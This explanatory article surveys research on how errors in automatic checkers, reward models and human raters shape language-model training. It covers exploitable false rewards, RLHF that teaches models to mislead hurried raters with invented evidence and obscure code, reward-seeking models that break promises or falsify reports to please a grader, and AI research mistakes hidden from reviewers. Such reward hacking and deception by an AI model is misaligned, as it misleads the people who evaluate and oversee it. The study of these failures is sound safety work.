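More capable models can still fail to use knowledge they have. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and all of them gave some wrong answers even though separate checks indicated that they had the relevant knowledge. A model may fail this way by following a familiar association instead of reasoning about the question, so such errors don't necessarily come from imitating people.

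Better scores on TruthfulQA also don't show that models have become direct translators. The benchmark's questions concern misconceptions that well-informed people recognise, and developers now train chatbots on feedback from raters who may recognise them too. A model that simulated a well-informed rater would say that breaking a mirror brings no bad luck, and so would a model that reported what it had learned about mirrors. Their answers would differ only where the model has better information than the raters and the raters are predictably wrong.

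## What happens when a model is rewarded by a checker that errs?

When a checker scores a model's own answers, training can change how often the checker errs. Random errors mostly slow the model's improvement. Errors the model can learn to trigger can stop that improvement or make the model much worse than it was at the start.

### From rewards to a training signal

Developers use automatic checkers on questions whose answers a program can test, such as sums with an answer key or programming tasks with a set of tests. The literature calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One step of a common version works as follows:

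1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's "advantage".
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

If one of four answers earns a reward, its advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

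Now suppose the checker makes random errors. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones, so it is 1 for a perfect checker. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones gives wrong answers an average reward of 0.1 and correct answers 0.8, so J is 0.7. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever reward correct and wrong answers have in common, so errors scale the remaining signal by J. The same quantity, written 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, measured how much signal remained in randomly wrong labels.

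Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. Errors change how long this takes but not the result. At J = 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps.
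- If J is zero, the rewards push the model in no particular direction.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

There are two qualifications. First, the model must sometimes answer correctly, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reinforce. Second, many developers penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which makes training settle at an intermediate accuracy that depends on J. Random errors can therefore lower the final accuracy as well as slow training.

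Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python tasks and flipping some of the rewards at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of tasks.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
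| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether the models trained at J = 0.3 would eventually have caught up.

False positives do more harm than false negatives at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to their results for late training, but those results favour a checker with no false negatives. The equation does explain the gap early in training. When the model is wrong 87% of the time, a checker that accepts no wrong programs and rejects 70% of correct ones rewards about 4% of programs. A checker that accepts every correct program and 70% of wrong ones rewards about 74%. The rarer rewards have a smaller standard deviation (0.19 instead of 0.44), and dividing by it makes the push about 2.3 times as strong. Once the model is right more than half the time, the checker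 with no false negatives gives the stronger push.

### Flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on 57,000 maths problems and flipped the rewards for a randomly chosen share f of them. They gave every correct answer to those problems a 0 and every wrong answer a 1, so J is 1 − 2f.

When the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, J was only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems. It reached 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. With 50% flipped, J is zero and the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts. With 30% flipped, J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower progress, but Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0%. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

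They flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers to do little harm, but later evidence suggests otherwise. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes an experiment by Plesner and colleagues on programming tasks. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of training without errors, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, flipping them all still gives them equal rewards, so none gains an advantage. Flipping only one gives that wrong answer a large advantage.

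In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases that often appear in careful reasoning. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space to answer. Much of the initial gain therefore seems to come from abilities that the model already had, and that almost any encouragement to reason would bring out. So the high score with 40% of questions flipped doesn't mean that the model learned much from the correct rewards.

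Completely random rewards can also raise a model's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Shao and colleagues in which such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the test may have been in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated arithmetic problems instead. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random or incorrect rewards gave it marginal gains at best, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse.

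### Wrong answer keys

A checker can also err because its answer key is wrong. Shao and colleagues reported that training on wrong keys, taken from a model's own mistakes, did almost as well on MATH-500 as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked those keys in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original comparison missed the same answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769.

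A model trained with only wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from a dataset that trains models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

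Lv and colleagues' results are closer to Zhu and Kang's than their descriptions suggest. Lv and colleagues call models robust to errors, while Zhu and Kang call errors destructive. With half the answer keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's best method scored about 3 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct keys. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions.

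Gupta and Joshi attribute the rest of the disagreement to the type of error. When flips are random, the rewards for similar questions mostly still favour correct answers, so the effects of the flips tend to cancel. Wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes can push the model towards the same bad habit on many questions. The model was already inclined to give those answers, and it received 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that a method that corrects for random errors didn't help, even when they gave it the true error rate.

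A wrong key matters less if the model never gives the answer in it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong key "active" if the model can produce an answer that matches it and "inactive" if it can't. With an inactive key, every answer gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, training with random numbers as keys left the model less accurate than before, even though such keys should rarely match its answers. The rare matches may explain this. If one answer in a group of 16 happens to match, its advantage is almost 3.9, however poor its reasoning.

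The type of error doesn't explain everything, though. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also replaced correct keys with a model's own most common wrong answers. In most of their tests, up to 30% wrong keys made little difference. Qwen models kept improving at maths and science with as many as 70% wrong, whereas Llama models got worse results from 50% onwards. So did Qwen on puzzles about graphs, which are probably rare in the text it had learned from. (Some of the "wrong" keys may have been right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned.)

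Rahman and colleagues found that Llama fitted wrong answer keys for maths problems almost as easily as correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. They then trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of extra mathematical text, followed by worked examples of reasoning. After both steps, the model could learn even when 70% of the keys were wrong, but the worked examples alone weren't enough.

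### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested many kinds of checker error on the same task. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and compare the rewards the model received with the correct ones. Each run lasted 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums.

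| Checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
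| Rejects answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects answers that don't use that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
| Accepts answers less than 10% away from the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers less than 100% away from the correct value | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
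| Accepts any answer that contains the name of a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

A delay means that the model learns more slowly but heads towards a similar accuracy. Some of OLMo's losses under random errors were still large after 500 steps, so a developer with a fixed budget could end up with a noticeably worse model.

Training plateaus when nearly all answers earn a reward. When the checker accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. The answers in a group then had equal rewards, so their advantages were zero and training stalled. The model kept what it had already learned, because coming close to the right value doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

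The two words had such different effects because each came with a different kind of answer. Models that learned to use the polite opening word put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while those that learned to mention the programming language wrote code for the sum that they couldn't run, then made up its output.

J would not have predicted this collapse. Before training, few answers contained the word, so the false-positive rate was low. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so J was 1 minus that rate, which was close to 1. J could not fall below zero at any false-positive rate, so accuracy would not have declined if the errors had been random.

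#### Conditional advantage

To predict which errors do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues defined a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated using the correct rewards. Suppose two of four answers are correct, with advantages of +1 each, and the other two are wrong, with advantages of −1 each. A pattern's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in the two correct answers, 0 if it appears in one correct answer and one wrong one, and −1 if it appears only in wrong answers.

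They then trained 51 models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The models had used each phrase in 5% to 15% of their answers before training. Four OLMo runs show how the results varied.

| What the phrase usually does | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Share of answers truly correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
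| Adds a number to the running total | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| Begins the addition | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| Announces a check of the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread and led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common, as when the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Rare ones did little harm and tended to disappear as the model improved. A developer would need to suspect the right pattern and have correct rewards for a sample of answers to calculate a conditional advantage.

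#### A smaller error that did more harm

The near-miss checker accepted answers on both sides of the correct value. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side, above or below. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start because its range was half as wide, but it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo.

They suggest that the one-sided range taught the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate. The two-sided range rewarded overestimates and underestimates equally. A developer who chose the checker with the lower error rate would have chosen the one-sided range, which did more harm.

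#### When the trigger is unreliable or out of reach

An error does less damage if the model can't rely on it. When the programming-language word earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally.

The starting model matters too. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote the programming-language word, so that error had no effect on it. But it collapsed under most versions of the near-miss error, which only caused a plateau in the main experiment. It could already get close to the right value, so rewarding near misses put little pressure on it to improve. OLMo3-32B, the largest model Egashira and colleagues tested, showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse as the two main models.

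### Why wrongly rejecting answers is usually less harmful

A false negative withholds a reward from a correct answer, but it doesn't reward a wrong one. If the checker rejects correct answers in a certain format, the model can get more reward by giving them in another. The false negatives then become rarer and training continues.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that caused errors in the language-detection program. Both models then improved at arithmetic after a long delay. A model can improve this way only if it can find a form of correct answer that the checker accepts. If the checker rejects everything on some subject, the model gets no useful signal on that subject.

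A false positive that the model can learn to trigger lets it earn a reward without being correct. As the model triggers it more often, the rewards contain less information about which answers are right. Training for longer doesn't help, because by then the model may be earning the maximum reward on every question.

The two kinds of error can also interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with false rewards for the polite opening word, and let the ban take priority. Qwen switched to Chinese and avoided the English word. Its training was only delayed, but OLMo collapsed completely.

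### Using a correct checker some of the time

A correct checker may be too expensive to use throughout training, so Egashira and colleagues tried using one on only some of the steps. For errors that caused a plateau, using it on one step in ten let the model reach most of the performance it would otherwise have lost, but later in training. For the error that caused collapse, using it on one step in ten slowed the decline only slightly, but using it on one step in two prevented it.

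In most cases, the models kept triggering the error but learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which earned rewards from both checkers. The faulty checker then gave every answer the same reward, which provided no training signal, so nearly all the learning came from the steps with the correct checker. If developers had removed the correct checker at that point, the models would have had no incentive to stay accurate.

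### Checkers that developers actually use

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, whereas Gupta and Joshi's survey gives error rates for ordinary checkers. These rates vary with what the checker tests. Rules that compare maths answers with a key seldom accept a wrong answer, but they typically reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because the notation is unexpected. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. When tests for computer programs err, they tend to do so by passing a wrong program whose mistake they don't cover.

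One comparison on MATH-500 found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Studies that trained models with ordinary checkers show why J alone is not enough to predict whether training will succeed, though both values here are well above zero and would suggest that either checker could work.

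| Checker's error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Maths rules reject unusual forms of correct answers | Score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 after repairing the errors |
| Incomplete tests accept some wrong programs | Training reward inflated by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate tasks almost unchanged |
| A logic checker tests the conclusions but not the rule behind them | True performance stalled from about step 250 while the reward kept rising |
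| A language model accepts certain stock phrases | 94% of outputs turned into one such phrase |
| A language model sometimes accepts empty answers | 5 of 10 maths runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers |

The incomplete program tests made systematic errors that the model didn't learn to exploit. Wrong programs earned no more reward as training went on, over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi put wrong answer keys in the same group because a model can't choose which questions have a wrong key, but that case is less clear. Zhu and Kang's model learned to collect more reward from wrong keys and lost accuracy by doing so, although it had no single trick that worked on every question.

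An error rate measured before training may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Nobody was training a model against that checker, so the drop came from the change in the answers alone. The survey therefore recommends measuring errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

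The evidence mostly comes from a few small models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, few used one with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that carry out long tasks. Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting a flawed checker even after training on examples that included such behaviour, but Qwen models of similar size did not resist. A model can't exploit an error if it can't produce the output that triggers it, so some errors that looked harmless in these experiments might be harmful with a more capable model.

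## What happens when the rater is a person or a model of people's preferences?

No program can check whether advice is wise or an essay is clear, so developers train a reward model on people's choices and use its scores as the reward. With unlimited data, a reward model would average out people's random mistakes but learn the biases they share. Because developers have limited data, some of the random mistakes also become permanent errors in the reward model. A language model trained to get high scores can exploit both the shared biases and these errors.

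### Quality plus bias

Most reward models rest on the assumption that every answer has a score, and that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more predictably people choose the higher one. Researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model. Let q be an answer's quality and b the effect of anything else that sways people, such as length or a confident tone. If s = q + b, then

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

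Training looks for rewards that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. With enough data, the gap between the rewards for A and B must equal s(A) − s(B), because no other gap gives the right chance. The reward is therefore quality plus bias. (A constant added to every reward would make no difference.)

Suppose answer A is accurate and plain, answer B is vaguer but sounds confident, and people choose B 62% of the time. At least two explanations fit this result.

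| Explanation | A's quality | A's bias | B's quality | B's bias | People who choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are swayed by confidence | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% |
| B is the better answer | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 62% |

A million more comparisons would measure the 62% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right. The reward model scores B half a point higher than A in both cases. Someone has to check the answers in another way to find out whether B should score higher.

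Random slips shrink the gap between the rewards but keep their order, as random label errors did with predicted risks. If people also press the wrong button 10% of the time, B's share falls from 62% to 60%.

### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

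Suppose 39% of a model's answers are correct, 60% are plainly wrong and 1% are wrong but very convincing. Correct answers have a quality of 2 and wrong ones 0. The reward model adds a bias of 3 to the convincing answers, so it scores them above the correct ones.

| Answers written per question | Average score of the chosen answer | Chosen answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 39% |
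| 4 | 1.78 | 83% |
| 16 | 2.15 | 85% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 37% |
| 500 | 2.99 | 1% |

With up to 16 answers, selection mostly helps, because a convincing wrong answer seldom turns up. With 100 answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and it always gets the highest score. A developer who looked only at the score would see steady improvement. Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way.

Quality can rise with n even when the ratings are biased. If quality and bias are unrelated and follow the same bell curve, the highest-rated of 16 answers is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in both. Selecting on quality alone would give 1.77 for quality, so the bias makes the gain smaller, but quality still rises with n. Quality collapses in the table because a few answers have a bias larger than any possible gain in quality.

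### How random mistakes become fixed ones

When a rater presses the wrong button and a reward model learns from the mistake, the model gives the same wrong score every time, even though the rater would probably press the right button the next day.

Suppose people don't care whether an answer contains the phrase "in short". In each of 20 training comparisons, two answers are equally good but only one has the phrase, so each choice is a coin toss. There is a 5.8% chance that people pick the answer with the phrase at least 14 times. If the data contain 1,000 such phrases, about 58 will look at least this popular. By the formula above, a reward model that fits those choices exactly adds 0.85 or more to the score of any answer with one of these phrases. A language model can then raise its score by using all 58, even though people don't care about any of them.

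More data shrinks these accidental bonuses. With 2,000 comparisons for each phrase, almost all the bonuses would be smaller than 0.1. Real reward models also remove some of the noise by treating similar answers alike instead of learning about each phrase separately. But training can lead the language model to write answers unlike any in the comparisons, and the comparisons provide little evidence about how those answers should be scored.

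Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied errors of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Using larger reward models or more comparisons reduced the problem. The large model's preferences were correct by definition, so the fall came entirely from what the smaller models had failed to learn. The experiment can't show what happens when the people themselves are biased.

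Noise in preferences can make a trained model much worse in practice. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, added several kinds of artificial noise to comparisons of summaries and chatbot replies. An extra 10 percentage points of noise could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 points, a much larger drop than the theory for unlimited data would suggest.

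A judge can also be exploitable because of what it is asked to score. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried scoring each investigation separately, either by how concerning it was or by pass or fail on a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

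Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, a setup that was harder to exploit. Comparison alone doesn't solve the problem, since confidence swayed people even when they were comparing A and B. The auditor also had to train on models with nothing hidden in them, or it would have raised too many false alarms.

### Training that makes people worse judges

If a language model exploits an accidental bonus for "in short", people should notice no improvement, because they never shared the error. If it exploits a bias that the reward model learned from people, it should fool people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model built from people's judgements.)

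In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. Because people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, which was close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness with people's verdicts (0.49).

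Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

| | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
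|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| People's error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

True correctness hardly changed. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

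Raters were right 57% of the time about the untrained model's answers. After training with the task-specific reward, they were right less than half the time, because the answers had changed. If a developer had used these later verdicts as labels for another round of training, most of the labels would have been wrong.

Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. Reduced effort wasn't the cause, since people spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters weren't responsible either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting. The most useful check was to train models with the true answers as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. The problem therefore came from errors in the reward, not from reinforcement learning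 itself.

Training had changed the outputs in ways that suit a hurried rater. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it backed a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

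Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so people had to rely on tests. Many of these programs passed every test people wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but people had easily recognised it as wrong.

All of this can happen without the model having any internal record that it is wrong. Wen and colleagues tested for such a record with a probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately flawed programs from a model other researchers had trained to write them. On the new programs, the probe did little better than guessing. It may have missed the relevant information, or the model may have had no record of the mistake and only learned a style of program that passes easy tests.

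The models had only seven billion parameters, and the programming reward imitated people's habits rather than being trained on their choices. The short time limits probably matter too, although wrong answers also misled the people in Recchia and colleagues' study, who had much more time.

### Does the model learn the task or the judge?

The programming model could have learned to pass simple tests without recognizing that someone was judging it. A more capable model might work out what its judge rewards and aim for that directly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Like a human simulator, a reward-seeker is hard to detect because it behaves as developers want whenever the judge rewards that behavior.

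Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs:

1. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
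3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of the preferences.

If both copies write in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is favoring the grader over users. This conclusion depends on the grader and users having opposing preferences, because a model that knew only the grader's preference might adopt it on the assumption that users would want the same.

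To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had learned to please. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. The original model had already leaned toward the grader.

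Højmark and colleagues then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average, later stages followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader's preferences was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

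Code style has no right answer, so they also tested a choice between honesty and success. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
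| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, even though the 9% alone would make it look more honest than the early model. A good score on an honesty test may therefore be weak evidence of how a reward-seeker would behave if it expected a different judge, or none.

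The experiment also suggests that a reward-seeking model could learn of a weakness in its judge by reading about it, and then exploit it without any trial and error. In the experiments with automatic checkers, a model could exploit an error only after happening to produce an output that triggered it. Højmark and colleagues never rewarded the o3 models for following the preferences in the documents, but the models still acted on what they had read.

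Højmark and colleagues examined whether later models might absorb the documents better, or remember them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither possibility accounted for the trend. Other reasons for caution remain. Both sets of documents had the side effect of making the early model break fewer promises. The documents also described an automatic code grader, so the results don't show that models learn to aim for human raters' approval.

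The result may not apply to every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or kind.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. Højmark and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

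### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a habit that isn't the reason for a reward, as long as the habit tends to appear in rewarded answers. A model can therefore learn to think about the grader even though developers never set out to reward that. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. If training copied each answer in proportion to its reward, the habit's share would rise to 27% in one step.

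*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this with a trait that doesn't affect the reward but is correlated with quality, which does. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if none of the model's outputs had it at the start. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population, predicted the changes closely.

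Reward-seeking therefore spreads if it helps a model earn rewards more than other habits do. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that varied training gives reward-seeking an advantage. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 practice answers. If they all go to one task, a trick that works only on that task gets up to 10,000 chances to improve. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, each task's own trick gets at most 100 chances. The habit of working out what the grader wants can still improve on all 10,000, if what the model learns on one task carries over to the rest.

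In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if there were enough different tasks. This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more than task-specific habits at the start, at least on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as they do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't make a reward-seeker better at it. The post calls this last assumption unrealistic and warns against taking the details too seriously.

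Readers of the post raised further objections. General skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, so varied training should favour them as well as reward-seeking. If a reward-seeker still has to learn the skills specific to each task, thinking about the grader may be extra work with little benefit. Habits specific to one kind of task may also make the best strategies come to mind more easily.

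Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework separates the training pressures that change how common a trait is, so that researchers can measure each one. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

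A wider variety of training tasks makes it harder for a model to rely on one trick, such as adding a phrase that a particular reward model scores highly. But a model that infers what each judge rewards can still do well on all of the tasks. Adding tasks where the judge and the developer disagree won't help if the judge still decides the reward.

Motives other than reward-seeking could also produce this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks.

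### Mistakes that reviewers miss

The same pressures could affect research that AI systems do for people. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to judge whether the next, more capable agents are safe. They argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it, because training for people's approval concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

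Training can concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers miss. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 mistakes, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. If training removes nine tenths of those 80 by penalising them, but has no effect on the other 20, the agent still makes 28 mistakes, and reviewers would miss 20 of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that reviewers notice | 80 | 8 |
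| Mistakes that reviewers miss | 20 | 20 |
| Share of mistakes that reviewers notice | 80% | 29% |

The agent has improved, but just as many mistakes get past the reviewers as before. The danger so far is that reviewers who find only eight mistakes may assume few are left, when there are 20 more.

Training does more harm if it also turns noticeable mistakes into ones that people miss. Wen and colleagues' results suggest it can, since people accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training. If the agent in the example disguised 20 of its noticeable mistakes instead of correcting them, the reviewers would miss 40.

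Bowkis and colleagues worry most about work that has no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly. Examples include deciding how much a test on a small, safe model reveals about a larger one, and combining many studies that may share a flaw. They also expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones, because the mistakes may look unfamiliar and agents with the same training may all make the same one. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

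Human researchers also want approval, and whole fields have been wrong for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects such mistakes, but they argue that AI safety researchers may not be able to do so in time, because the experiment that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. They also think training puts AI agents under more pressure to win approval than human researchers face.

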